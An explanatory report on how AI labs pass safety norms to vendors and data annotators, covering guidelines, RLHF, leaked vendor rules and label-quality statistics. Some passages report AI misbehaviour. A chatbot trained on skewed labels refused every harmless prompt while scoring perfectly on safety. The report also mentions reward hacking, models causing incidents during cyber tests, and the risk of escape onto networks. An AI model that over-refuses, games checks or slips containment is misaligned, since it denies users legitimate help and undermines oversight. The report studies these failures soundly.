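# Knowledge sharing and trust between AI developers and their contractors and data annotators

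## Who does the work and what must pass between them

Companies that develop large AI models rely heavily on people they do not employ. These people write example answers for a chatbot to imitate, judge which of two answers is better, build practice tasks, try to provoke dangerous behaviour and test models before release. Some are workers in Nairobi who earn a couple of hundred dollars a month, and others are doctors, lawyers or security researchers. The developer has to explain what it considers good behaviour to all of them, though it never meets most of them, and it needs them to report anything that looks wrong.

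In this report, a *lab* is a company that develops large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. An *annotator* is someone who labels, ranks, writes or corrects material for training or testing a model, whatever their job title ("rater", "tasker", "AI trainer"). A *vendor* is a company that supplies a lab with annotators or with the finished data they produce. An *outside evaluator* is an organisation or hired expert, not on the lab's staff, that tests a model's abilities, safety or security.

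### Vendors, annotators and the size of the supply chain

Vendors are mainly outsourcing companies or crowdwork platforms. An outsourcing company hires staff, often under precarious contracts, to work for a client. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) contrasts this arrangement with crowdwork platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where individuals pick up tasks online, usually as independent contractors paid per task. The type of vendor affects whom an annotator can ask for help. An outsourcing company's employee has a supervisor and perhaps an office, while a platform worker may have only a chat channel.

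Labs rarely name their suppliers, so any count of vendors is rough. The most useful one comes from SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that investigates multinational corporations. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (March 2026) maps suppliers using press reports, trade union statements and company publications. Crunchbase data show almost 500 companies collecting and labelling data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Amazon uses 18, and Google and Microsoft use 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, though much of the labour happens in poorer countries. Silva says the map is probably incomplete. It covers only those five firms, so vendors that serve only OpenAI or Anthropic would not appear on it. It also includes some work unrelated to chatbots, such as labelling street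 scenes for self-driving cars.

Several companies can stand between an AI lab and a data worker. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. The union AWU-CWA and the research group TechEquity found "complex webs of contractors" in the United States too, where they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15.

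However, a lab can closely monitor annotators even when another company employs them. A former employee of Sama, an outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi, told Arends that she and her colleagues trained Meta's AI systems inside Meta's own software, which also tracked their productivity. Sama's only software was for attendance.

Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* divides annotators into generalists, who label large everyday datasets, and experts, such as doctors who label medical data or lawyers who label legal answers. Expert annotation has become a large business. According to the news site Bianet, platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruit coders, bankers and journalists to write difficult prompts, check a model's reasoning and grade its output. Bianet puts Mercor's annualised gross revenue at roughly $2 billion in June 2026. Arends quotes a forecast that put the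 whole data-labelling market at $1.2 billion in 2024 and $10.2 billion by 2034. That forecast looks low given Mercor's revenue, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

### The kinds of work

The basic recipe is public. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model that had only learned to continue text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test, and the training had three steps:

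1. Contractors wrote *example answers* to prompts, and the model trained on imitating them. This dataset covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt. Records of this kind are *preference data*. OpenAI used them, over some 33,000 prompts, to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answer a contractor would prefer and gives each answer a score.
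3. The main model then practised on about 31,000 further prompts by *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human labelled anything in this step. The reward model's score stood in for the contractors.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the judgements of forty people, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A separate group who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the contractors weren't simply favouring a model trained on their own work. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to "human values" in general.

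Labs still buy this kind of work. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

Contractors and annotators now also write rubrics and build reinforcement-learning environments. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often with points attached, that a person or another model uses to grade a single answer. A *reinforcement-learning environment* is a practice setting with an automatic check, such as a copy of a software project with a bug in it and a test that passes when the bug is gone. A person has to design the task and decide what counts as success. If the check accepts a shortcut, training rewards the shortcut, a problem known as reward hacking.

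*Red teaming* means attacking a model to find where its safeguards fail. OpenAI reported for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, before launching GPT-4o in 2024.

*Pre-release evaluation* is broader. Testers try to establish what a model can do and whether the lab's claims about it are accurate. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three forms. Outside organisations may run their own tests on early versions of a model, review the lab's methods where repeating its experiments would take too much infrastructure, or supply specialists who try realistic tasks and report how much the model helped. This work supplements the lab's own testing. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of its September models in-house, though it says that external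 evaluators' input informed its launch decision.

### One preference label, from policy to model

A misunderstanding can easily get into a model through a label. Suppose a user in Kenya tells a chatbot that they want to hurt themselves and asks for methods.

The lab has already decided, in principle, what the model should do. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified version of OpenAI's process, in which a content policy defines which requests are unsafe and a behaviour policy defines how the model should respond to each kind. For this request, the model should decline to give methods and offer an empathetic apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state.

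Researchers then have to turn the policy into *guidelines*, written instructions precise enough that different annotators reach the same judgement. Mu and colleagues give a simplified rule for a different case, a request that the model should refuse flatly. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer that briefly apologises and says the model can't comply gets 7. The annotator takes off a point for each bad quality, such as a judgemental tone, and gives 1 to any answer that contains the forbidden content. Even with a rule this specific, the annotator has to decide what sounds judgemental.

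The guidelines then go to the vendor, which trains the annotators and may write its own notes to help them. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) allows experienced vendors to write such notes but requires the client's project managers to check them for accuracy and consistency. The check matters because if a trainer at the vendor reduces two pages of policy to "good answers include a helpline", the annotator works from that summary.

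An annotator may have to compare two answers that both kindly decline a user's request. Answer A gives the number of a US suicide hotline, while answer B urges the user to contact local services. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favoured answers with the US number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The instructions did not cover this choice, so the annotators relied on their own sense of what help looks like and were not necessarily careless.

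From here on the process is arithmetic. A common way to train a reward model is to give each answer a score, *r*, and to treat the chance that an annotator prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while an answer that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If six in ten annotators pick A, the hotline answer, it ends up about 0.4 points ahead. This lead is small, but reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whatever scores higher, on thousands of prompts that no annotator has seen. The formula also leaves out the annotator's reason, and "I assumed the user was American" produces the same label as "this answer is safer everywhere".

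The hotline labels came from an experiment, so the last steps here describe a mechanism and not a known fault in a product. Still, Mu and colleagues say that vague safety instructions lead to models that are over-cautious or judgemental in tone. Fixing this often means relabelling old data or collecting more, which is slow and expensive. To avoid relying on annotators for safety labels, they broke the policy into yes-or-no statements ("the response contains a short apology"), had a language model check each one, and added the result directly to the reward. The researchers labelled 518 answers themselves to tune the checker. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, this method scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a version trained on human safety labels, though OpenAI designed both sides of that comparison. Annotators were still needed to rank answers for helpfulness, which the main reward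 model relied on.

### Knowledge that has to move down, up and sideways

Labs give workers norms through guidelines, and they have to explain the purpose behind them too. An annotator who knows that a chatbot serves users in every country has a reason to mark down an American phone number even if no rule mentions phone numbers. Labs also need to share hazards, such as disturbing material an annotator may see or what a model might do if it escapes onto a network during an evaluation. After models caused security incidents during external cyber tests in 2026, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of a test with evaluators, when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards, and what isolation it expects.

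Annotators and contractors need to tell the developer about mistakes in the guidelines and cases the guidelines do not cover, and to pass on warnings. Two Meta projects show unusually clearly how this can work, although both concern models that outline objects in images and video, where a wrong answer is much easier to spot than in conversation. For *SAM 2* (2024), the research team met the annotators every week, and annotators could also write to the researchers through a shared spreadsheet and a chat group. For *SAM 3* (2025), the weekly meeting was with the vendor, and the spreadsheet held the researchers' answers to the vendor's questions about ambiguous cases, so an annotator's doubts reached the researchers only if someone at the vendor chose to pass them on. Meta's team updated the guidelines frequently as ambiguous cases came up and credits the process with fewer repeated errors.

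Elsewhere, workers have almost no way to raise problems with the people above them, though the example here is one person's account of one project. A communications expert who worked for a leading lab through a talent platform told Bianet that team leads rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changes to the guidelines, and that some had put "No DMs!" on their profiles.

Workers also share knowledge with each other. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) found that data workers in Brazil had organised their own groups, where they asked each other how to complete tasks. The vendor Appen tells its workers not to discuss confidential information in outside groups. This rule is understandable, because a vendor or worker with several clients could carry one lab's methods to another. Google reportedly cut ties with Scale AI in 2025 over this concern,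 after Meta agreed to buy 49% of the company. But because guidelines are usually confidential, the rule also stops annotators from explaining confusing instructions to each other.

### Trust, and what each party risks

All of this depends on people telling each other things that could harm their own interests. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Trust rests on three judgements about the other party. *Ability* is competence in a particular area, so a vendor that is excellent at checking code may be poor at judging answers about self-harm. *Benevolence* is a wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it.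 *Integrity* means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation. People often cooperate with those they distrust if a strong enough control will punish bad behaviour. A lab that tracks every click and checks labels against known answers can get usable data from annotators without trusting them. These controls are much less useful for drawing out doubts and warnings, because the lab can't check for something it doesn't know exists. People also need more than predictability from the other side before they will speak up, since they won't bring bad news to a boss who they know will punish them for it.

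The theory describes one individual's trust in another, so applying it to companies takes some care. Bianet interviewed a man who had spent two years on a 30-person project for the Russian search company Yandex and had come to trust his team leaders. Then an email ended the project without notice. He may have judged his team leaders correctly, but he had learned little from this about whoever made the decision.

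Annotators mostly risk losing income. Workers on the project with the "No DMs!" profiles worried that one poorly rated task could end their contract, so even asking a question can feel like admitting a mistake. Vendors face a similar problem on a larger scale. Silva found vendors that got between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client. Google supplied about 30% of Appen's revenue when it announced in 2024 that it was ending their contract, and Appen then cut at least 100 jobs. A vendor that depends so heavily on one client has an obvious motive to keep bad news about a project to itself.

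The lab risks receiving flawed data that it cannot easily detect and having its plans leaked. It may also give outside evaluators unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and must trust them to contain those models. Evaluators stake their reputations on tests they cannot run without the lab's help. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on the findings, but its evaluators sign *non-disclosure agreements*, contracts that forbid them to reveal specified information, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. An evaluator who finds something embarrassing must therefore trust OpenAI to let the public hear about it.

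## How written instructions carry a lab's safety norms to annotators

Annotators learn what a lab wants mainly from written guidelines. Some labs have written only a sentence or two and left the rest to the annotator's intuition, while others have written detailed scoring rules with examples. The fullest public accounts of these guidelines date from 2022 to 2024 and describe fairly openly what went wrong.

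### The cycle from policy to revised guidelines

Projects differ, but the work usually goes through something like these steps:

1. *Policy.* The lab's staff decide which requests are risky and how the model should respond. The example policy that Mu and colleagues used at OpenAI covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It also marks out what is allowed, so the model should agree to write a story in which a character dies by suicide.
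2. *Guidelines.* Researchers turn the policy into instructions for a particular task and explain what to do when two goals conflict.
3. *Worked examples.* The researchers apply the rules to specific answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told contractors that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer has to correct the premise. Replying that the reason isn't clear would be misleading. An annotator might not have worked that out from the word "truthful".
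4. *Qualifying test.* Researchers label a small set of examples themselves, give candidates the same set, and keep those whose answers come close to their own. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), some researchers also pick out the best performers as "super raters".
5. *Calibration round.* New annotators all label the same trial batch, and the team discusses the answers on which they differ before any labels count. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, did something lighter for a research chatbot called Sparrow. As Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) explain in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, participants clicked through an interactive tutorial and answered questions that checked their comprehension.
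6. *Live work.* Annotators label real material and ask about cases that the guidelines don't cover. OpenAI's researchers answered such questions in a shared chat room.
7. *Revision.* Researchers audit a sample of the labels, look for gaps in the instructions and tell annotators what has changed. Mu and colleagues describe doing this weekly.

Revising instructions is expensive because a new rule doesn't correct the labels people produced under the old one. But it is hard to avoid, since researchers often find out what they want by watching other people try to apply their instructions. Early in the InstructGPT project, contractors had to mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. For example, a toxic paragraph is harmful coming from a chatbot but might be useful to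 a company building a toxicity filter. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrates a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

### Three designs from 2022

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which each published a detailed account of their human feedback in 2022, had given their annotators very different amounts of instruction.

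OpenAI screened candidates by having them flag sensitive text, rank model answers, write replies to delicate prompts, and say which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels on the flagging and ranking tasks, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies. They treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

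OpenAI told contractors producing training data for InstructGPT to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Training put helpfulness first because a model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and Ouyang and colleagues had not yet worked out when it should refuse or how to stop it from refusing innocent requests too. The model learned from the training labels, so it could learn to follow harmful instructions even if contractors followed their guidelines perfectly. InstructGPT followed most instructions even where this could do harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

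The evaluation guidelines also show that such a priority is complicated to spell out. Contractors were to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer unless the other one was much more helpful, was only slightly worse on truth and harm, and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as therapy or a loan application. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that contractors consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, and told them to use their best judgement.

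A sensible instruction can also have too strong an effect. OpenAI asked contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the finished model tended to hedge on easy questions. When asked about a cannonball hitting a pumpkin, it listed the many unpredictable factors involved, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that contractors had rewarded hedging in general and that the reward model learned to do the same.

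Anthropic deliberately gave its workers much less to read. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic largely left them to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers reasoned that human feedback is most valuable where people's intuitions are complex and hard to formalise but easy to draw out. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would make up for some noise.

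The researchers selected workers by their writing rather than by the quality of their labels. About 20 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk had produced some 80% of the data from the early group. The researchers read samples of these people's conversations and kept those who wrote well and on varied subjects. They assumed that someone who has an interesting conversation with a model probably also has good judgement about its replies.

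Crowdworkers' ordinary intuitions evidently capture much of what a lab wants. A reward model trained on their choices picked the better answer 86% of the time on a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic had written to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another research group had reported an average human score of 75% on the same test.

Anthropic's approach was weaker on honesty. It told workers that lying isn't helpful, but it didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred replies with links that led nowhere. In its three most confident mistakes on the test, the reward model favoured a polished but misleading answer over an admission of ignorance. The workers' habits may not fully explain these mistakes, because people had written the test answers and the reward model had trained only on text written by models. Still, someone choosing quickly by feel could easily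 reward an answer that looks thorough.

Light instructions also left the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness unresolved. Workers judged each in a separate task, so they never had to weigh one against the other. A reward model trained on only one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other. The researchers also later regretted asking workers who were trying to provoke the model to pick the *worse* reply, since this produced many examples of bad behaviour and few of how to respond well. They advised other teams to have workers choose the better reply.

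At DeepMind, Glaese and colleagues split the goals of helpful, correct and harmless conversation into 23 short rules for Sparrow, each of which made sense on its own. One is "Do not offer financial advice", with a note that general questions about investment are fine. An annotator received one rule, tried to make the model break it, and judged whether the model had broken it. The researchers drew on existing studies of harmful language and consulted an in-house legal expert about the rules on legal, financial and medical advice.

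An experiment also tested whether writing specific rules was worth the effort. In about half of 1,078 conversations, annotators tried to make the model break one specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it break a single general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then judged the conversations against all the rules, with two people working independently on each judgement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. Specific rules improved agreement, although raters still often disagreed.

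People testing the model against the general rule had all the specific harm rules in their instructions as examples of what harm might mean. They were still less likely to get the model to break a specific rule than people whom the researchers had asked to test that rule, and they seem to have seldom thought of testing for financial advice. This is good evidence that including a rule in written instructions doesn't ensure that people will apply it. However, at least 19 of the conversations that people held under the general rule exposed harms that none of the specific rules covered.

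Comparing the three labs' agreement figures doesn't show whether more instruction produces more agreement. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. These figures cover different pairs of people judging different material. OpenAI also hired a second group of contractors without a screening test, and they agreed with each other slightly more often (77%) than the contractors who had passed one. DeepMind's experiment is much the best evidence that specific instructions bring annotators closer together, because it was the only one in which people judged the same conversations with and without specific instructions.

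### Why longer guidelines don't solve the problem

People can often recognise a good answer without being able to state the rule they used. Philosophers call this *tacit knowledge*, and it is as much a problem for guideline writers as for their readers.

Glaese and colleagues published a disagreement among themselves about one of Sparrow's replies. A user had asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend and said they would like someone kind and caring, like Sparrow. Sparrow replied that it couldn't feel love, and that in any case the user wanted a man and it clearly wasn't one. One researcher objected that this assumed the user was a woman. A colleague pointed out that the user had asked for a boyfriend and that Sparrow had assumed nothing else, and the first researcher changed their mind. Then another researcher complained that Sparrow hadn't made it clear that it has no gender. These researchers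 had worked on the rules and still needed a conversation to decide whether one reply was good, whereas an annotator working alone would have recorded a first impression.

Annotators may not notice that they are reading the guidelines differently from one another. When OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT contractors, all 19 who replied agreed that the instructions were clear, more than half of them strongly. Yet OpenAI's contractors disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons. The survey was voluntary, so it may have missed contractors who were confused. But everyone can find an instruction clear and still interpret it differently. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of research on training with human feedback, notes that agreement can be low even though labs typically screen labelers and give them comprehensive instructions that include guidance on unusual cases.

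The obvious response to each new disagreement is to add another paragraph to the instructions. Some of the most direct evidence on where this leads comes from automated driving. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on 19 interviews about labelling camera, radar and laser data, held with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK. One interviewee, a perception expert at an annotation company, said that the company often revised its clients' guidelines and that annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages to understand them. This remark doesn't show how long guidelines usually are, but ambiguous instructions were the consistency problem that interviewees raised most often, and several blamed guidelines that were too complicated or too descriptive.

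Making instructions longer helps less than expected for a few reasons. Annotators work under time pressure and can't keep dozens of pages in mind, and the Sparrow experiment suggests that they struggle with even a fairly short list. New rules can also contradict old ones, and the people writing them can only cover situations they have thought of. An expert at a carmaker told Saeeda and colleagues that nobody can write explicit guidelines for unknown scenarios. Annotators on one project had to decide whether a person on a scooter counted as a relevant pedestrian. Another project used a list of object types from the United States that didn't include trams. As with the American hotline number, people had assumed their own surroundings without noticing.

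Instructions also change as they pass between companies. One researcher told the interviewers that carmakers define requirements but may not share them directly with suppliers, and that the instructions are "incomplete or altered" by the time they reach annotators. An engineer at a carmaker said that teams that do their own labelling lose details because they explain them in meetings, nobody writes them down, and people forget.

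Applying these findings to chatbots requires care. Saeeda and colleagues mostly interviewed engineers, quality specialists and researchers, so the annotators' perspective is second-hand. People can also usually agree on where a pedestrian is once they look closely, but they can't always agree on whether a reply sounds judgemental. I would guess that the hand-off problem is worse for conversational norms, because a garbled instruction is harder to spot when there is no obvious right answer, but the study didn't test that.

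Annotators can't teach a model some norms by labelling individual replies. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, and an annotator could check whether a given reply broke it. But if a model hardly ever mentioned women when users asked about notable scientists, each reply might be acceptable and the problem would appear only across thousands of them. More detailed guidelines wouldn't help an annotator see it in a single conversation. Glaese and colleagues found that training on their rules made Sparrow better at following them but slightly increased some biases of this kind. On one test with questions whose correct answer was "I don't know", bias towards stereotyped answers rose in 10 of 11 categories.

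### Surge AI's safety guidelines

Outsiders rarely get to read the guidelines vendors use. In July 2025, however, the magazine Inc. reported on an exposed set of safety guidelines from Surge AI, a large vendor that hires contractors through a subsidiary called DataAnnotation.Tech. According to Futurism's account of the report, the document was last updated in July 2024 and covered subjects including medical advice, sexual content, hate speech and violence.

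The examples show that workers had to do more than spot forbidden topics. A chatbot should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people want to push an agenda on others, but it should agree to tell a good joke about gay people, as long as the joke isn't insulting and doesn't put them at risk of harm. Both requests mention the same group, so workers had to judge how the answer would affect that group. People from different places also disagree about whether a joke is insulting.

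The ruling on burglary is even harder to apply. The chatbot should not answer someone who asks how to break into an office building, but it may give a general, high-level explanation of avoiding security and looking for unsecured entrances. The permitted explanation seems to be a rough answer to the forbidden question. The intended distinction is presumably between useful instructions and general description, which is reasonable, but a worker has to decide how much detail turns one into the other. Under the guidelines, the chatbot also should not encourage anything "illegal", but what is illegal depends on the country.

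Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, and that its examples were intentionally provocative because models have to learn what danger looks like. The document was last updated in July 2024, but Surge could have written most of it earlier. Surge trains models for labs including Anthropic, but Futurism's account doesn't establish that any particular lab approved these rulings or trained a model on them. The document is therefore better evidence of the kind of judgement vendors ask annotators to make than of why any chatbot behaves as it does.

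### A missing instruction and a model that refused everything

The guidelines had no rule about location, and some annotators favoured responses that gave the American hotline number. This was a sensible guess, because a number to call looks more useful than general advice to seek help. A lab could fix this by adding a rule about location, writing a few examples and relabelling the affected comparisons. Mu and colleagues don't report that any model learned this preference, though.

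A different gap in the same project did affect a model, and the researchers traced it from start to finish. The annotators knew OpenAI's content and behaviour policies and had labelled similar prompts for several months. For each prompt, they generated four answers and scored them from 1 to 7, aiming for a spread of scores.

Some of the prompts looked dangerous but were harmless, such as a request to classify a piece of hateful text. OpenAI wanted the model to help in these cases, so it needed examples in which a refusal got a *low* score. The instructions asked for "diverse" answers but didn't specify how often the four answers should include a refusal. An annotator could reasonably have produced a range of scores with one good answer, one mediocre one and two poor ones, without thinking to include a refusal.

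Only a third of the harmless prompts had the negative examples the researchers needed. Across the safety data, refusals that annotators scored well outnumbered those they scored badly by three to one. The reward model came to give refusals almost the same score as helpful answers, even on harmless prompts. When OpenAI trained a chatbot against that reward model, the chatbot refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. The safety labels had this effect even though they made up only about 1% of all the preference data.

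The chatbot also got a perfect safety score, because it refused every request and so never produced anything dangerous. A team that measured only safety would have considered it a success.

The researchers repaired the data by hand, replacing one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 they had compiled, and then trained again. They also had to explain to annotators, with concrete examples, what they meant by "diverse". The second model stopped refusing everything, but when researchers on the team judged the results, it still refused about 15% of harmless prompts, compared with about 2% for a version trained without safety labels. It gave no unsafe answers, though the test included only 70 prompts that called for a refusal.

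The fault could have arisen without anyone breaking a rule or mislabeling an answer. An audit of individual labels would probably have missed it, since each score could be correct while the proportions were wrong. Mu and colleagues add that researchers often discover such problems only after the final stage of training, long after the annotators have finished the batch.

### When a model applies the rules

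Experiences like this are partly why labs now use models for some of the judging. With AI feedback, a language model scores or compares answers according to written instructions, and the lab trains on those judgements instead of, or alongside, human ones. This changes who has to understand the norms.

In Mu and colleagues' method, annotators judged only helpfulness, on prompts that contained no unsafe requests. They didn't need to know the safety policy, so the lab never had to send it through a vendor. When the researchers corrected an instruction, they could apply the correction to every answer at once, without asking anyone to redo months of work.

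A grading model can also misread instructions. Mu and colleagues found that models were more accurate when they answered one narrow question at a time than when they rated a reply against the whole policy. DeepMind had learned much the same lesson with people. Accuracy also depended heavily on the model's ability, with the largest grader answering about 94% of these narrow questions correctly and the smallest only 44%. A grader that misunderstands a rule makes the same mistake on every answer it scores, while a careless annotator spoils only their own labels. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach reduces human supervision and could magnify a model's biases.

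The new method also still needed balanced examples. At first the trained chatbot was poor at the sympathetic style OpenAI wanted for self-harm, even though the researchers had written explicit rules for it. It improved when they increased the number of self-harm prompts in training from roughly a quarter of the number of harmless prompts to about the same number.

Labs also face the choice between intuition and explicit rules when a model judges answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model uses a list of written principles. Mu and colleagues objected that a principle such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the model to decide what harm is, much as Anthropic had once left it to crowdworkers. Their own detailed rules give the lab more control, but they suit behaviour that someone can describe precisely. A rule that defines a good essay is much harder to write than one that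 bans slang, so the researchers expected labs to keep using human preferences for qualities like that.

Rubrics put more of the burden on the people who write them, who have to foresee what good and bad answers might look like, while an annotator comparing two answers only has to react to what is on the screen. Suppose a doctor writes a rubric for the self-harm prompt and gives points for "provides a crisis line". An American number then earns full marks from every grader, human or machine, wherever the user lives. If the doctor instead writes "points to help that is available where the user lives, or asks where they are", an American number alone doesn't earn the points when the user is in Kenya. The second version is only a few words longer, but the doctor has to think of such a user before writing it.

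Labs have also begun to publish the principles behind their instructions. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in 2024, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. These documents are closer to policies than to working guidelines, so someone still has to translate them into instructions for each task. But annotators and vendors can use them to check a confusing instruction against what the lab says it wants, which a worker who sees only the vendor's summary can't do.

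## How labs check the work and decide whom to rely on

Even with good guidelines, a lab has to check whether annotators follow them. It can't compare most labels with correct answers, because if it had those answers it wouldn't need annotators. Labs and vendors therefore check a small part of the work directly and infer the quality of the rest by comparing annotators' answers with one another.

### Gold tasks, repeated labels and reviewers

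A *gold task* is one whose answer the lab or vendor has already settled. The vendor mixes gold tasks into ordinary work without marking them, and an annotator's score on them estimates that annotator's accuracy on the rest.

Suppose one task in twenty is gold, and the vendor keeps annotators who get at least 16 out of 20 gold tasks right. Someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 96% chance of passing, and someone who is right 60% of the time has about a 5% chance. But someone who is right 80% of the time has a 63% chance, so the result depends heavily on luck for people near the cutoff. Each annotator also has to complete 400 tasks before the vendor has 20 gold results.

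The estimate is only good if gold tasks resemble the rest of the work. They often don't, because people tend to pick ones with obvious answers. An annotator can score perfectly on flat refusals and still do badly on the doubtful cases that cause most of the problems. Annotators may also learn to recognise gold tasks and tell each other the answers.

A wrong gold answer does more damage than a wrong ordinary label. If 5 of the 20 gold answers are wrong, an annotator who judges every task correctly gets 15 and fails, while someone who makes the same mistakes as the author of the answer key gets 20. In the hotline example, an author who assumed that every user was American would penalize the annotators who noticed that the user was in Kenya. One easy safeguard is to recheck any gold task that otherwise reliable annotators keep failing.

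*Repeated labelling* means giving the same task to several people who can't see one another's answers. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With five annotators, this rises to 94%. The improvement is smaller when annotators are less accurate. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%.

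Each extra label costs about as much as the first, so it makes sense to collect them for difficult items. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for teaching AI agents which private details they should pass on when they write a message for a user. The researchers collected at least two annotations for each training item and three for each test item, and they asked more people when there was no clear majority.

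Many vendors also arrange annotators in tiers. One person does the task, a more experienced reviewer corrects or rejects it, and someone at the vendor or the lab audits a sample of the work the reviewer passed. This suits written answers and rubrics, which differ from person to person and so can't be checked by majority vote.

A reviewer usually sees the first annotator's answer before forming a view. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, reports that people who check a machine's suggested label are much more likely to confirm a plausible one than to do the harder work of disagreeing. That finding is about machine suggestions, but a reviewer looking at a colleague's finished answer is in a similar position. If a reviewer has misread the guidelines, the annotators in the tier below also soon learn to misread them in the same way.

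### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can make annotators look more reliable than they are. If 95% of answers are safe, two people who mark everything safe without reading will agree every time. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much two people's agreement exceeds what would be expected by chance.

Say that annotators A and B label the same 100 answers:

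| | B says unsafe | B says safe |
|---|---|---|
| A says unsafe | 20 | 10 |
| A says safe | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each of them marks 30 answers unsafe and 70 safe. If they had handed out labels at those rates without looking at the answers, both would have said "unsafe" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both would have said "safe" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

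κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call values between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate". The label comes from a 1977 scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who admitted that its divisions were arbitrary.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so it depends heavily on how common each label is. In PrivacyAlign, annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task required. They agreed at similar rates, 78.4% of the time on leaks and 75.8% on omissions, but kappa was 0.558 for leaks and only 0.120 for omissions. Annotators marked omissions in 16.5% of responses, and two people who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time.

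Tamber and colleagues say that the low figure largely reflects this base rate, and that the majority label matched their own gold labels better than kappa would suggest. That is a fair defence of the majority label, but 76% agreement where chance alone gives 72% means that a single annotator's view on omissions is worth very little. The annotators also didn't see the records the agent had looked up. They read only the story, the user's instruction and the two responses, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other response happened to include the missing detail, and more care would not have fixed this.

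Kappa also doesn't measure whether the annotators are right. Two people who misread a rule in the same way can have a kappa of 1.

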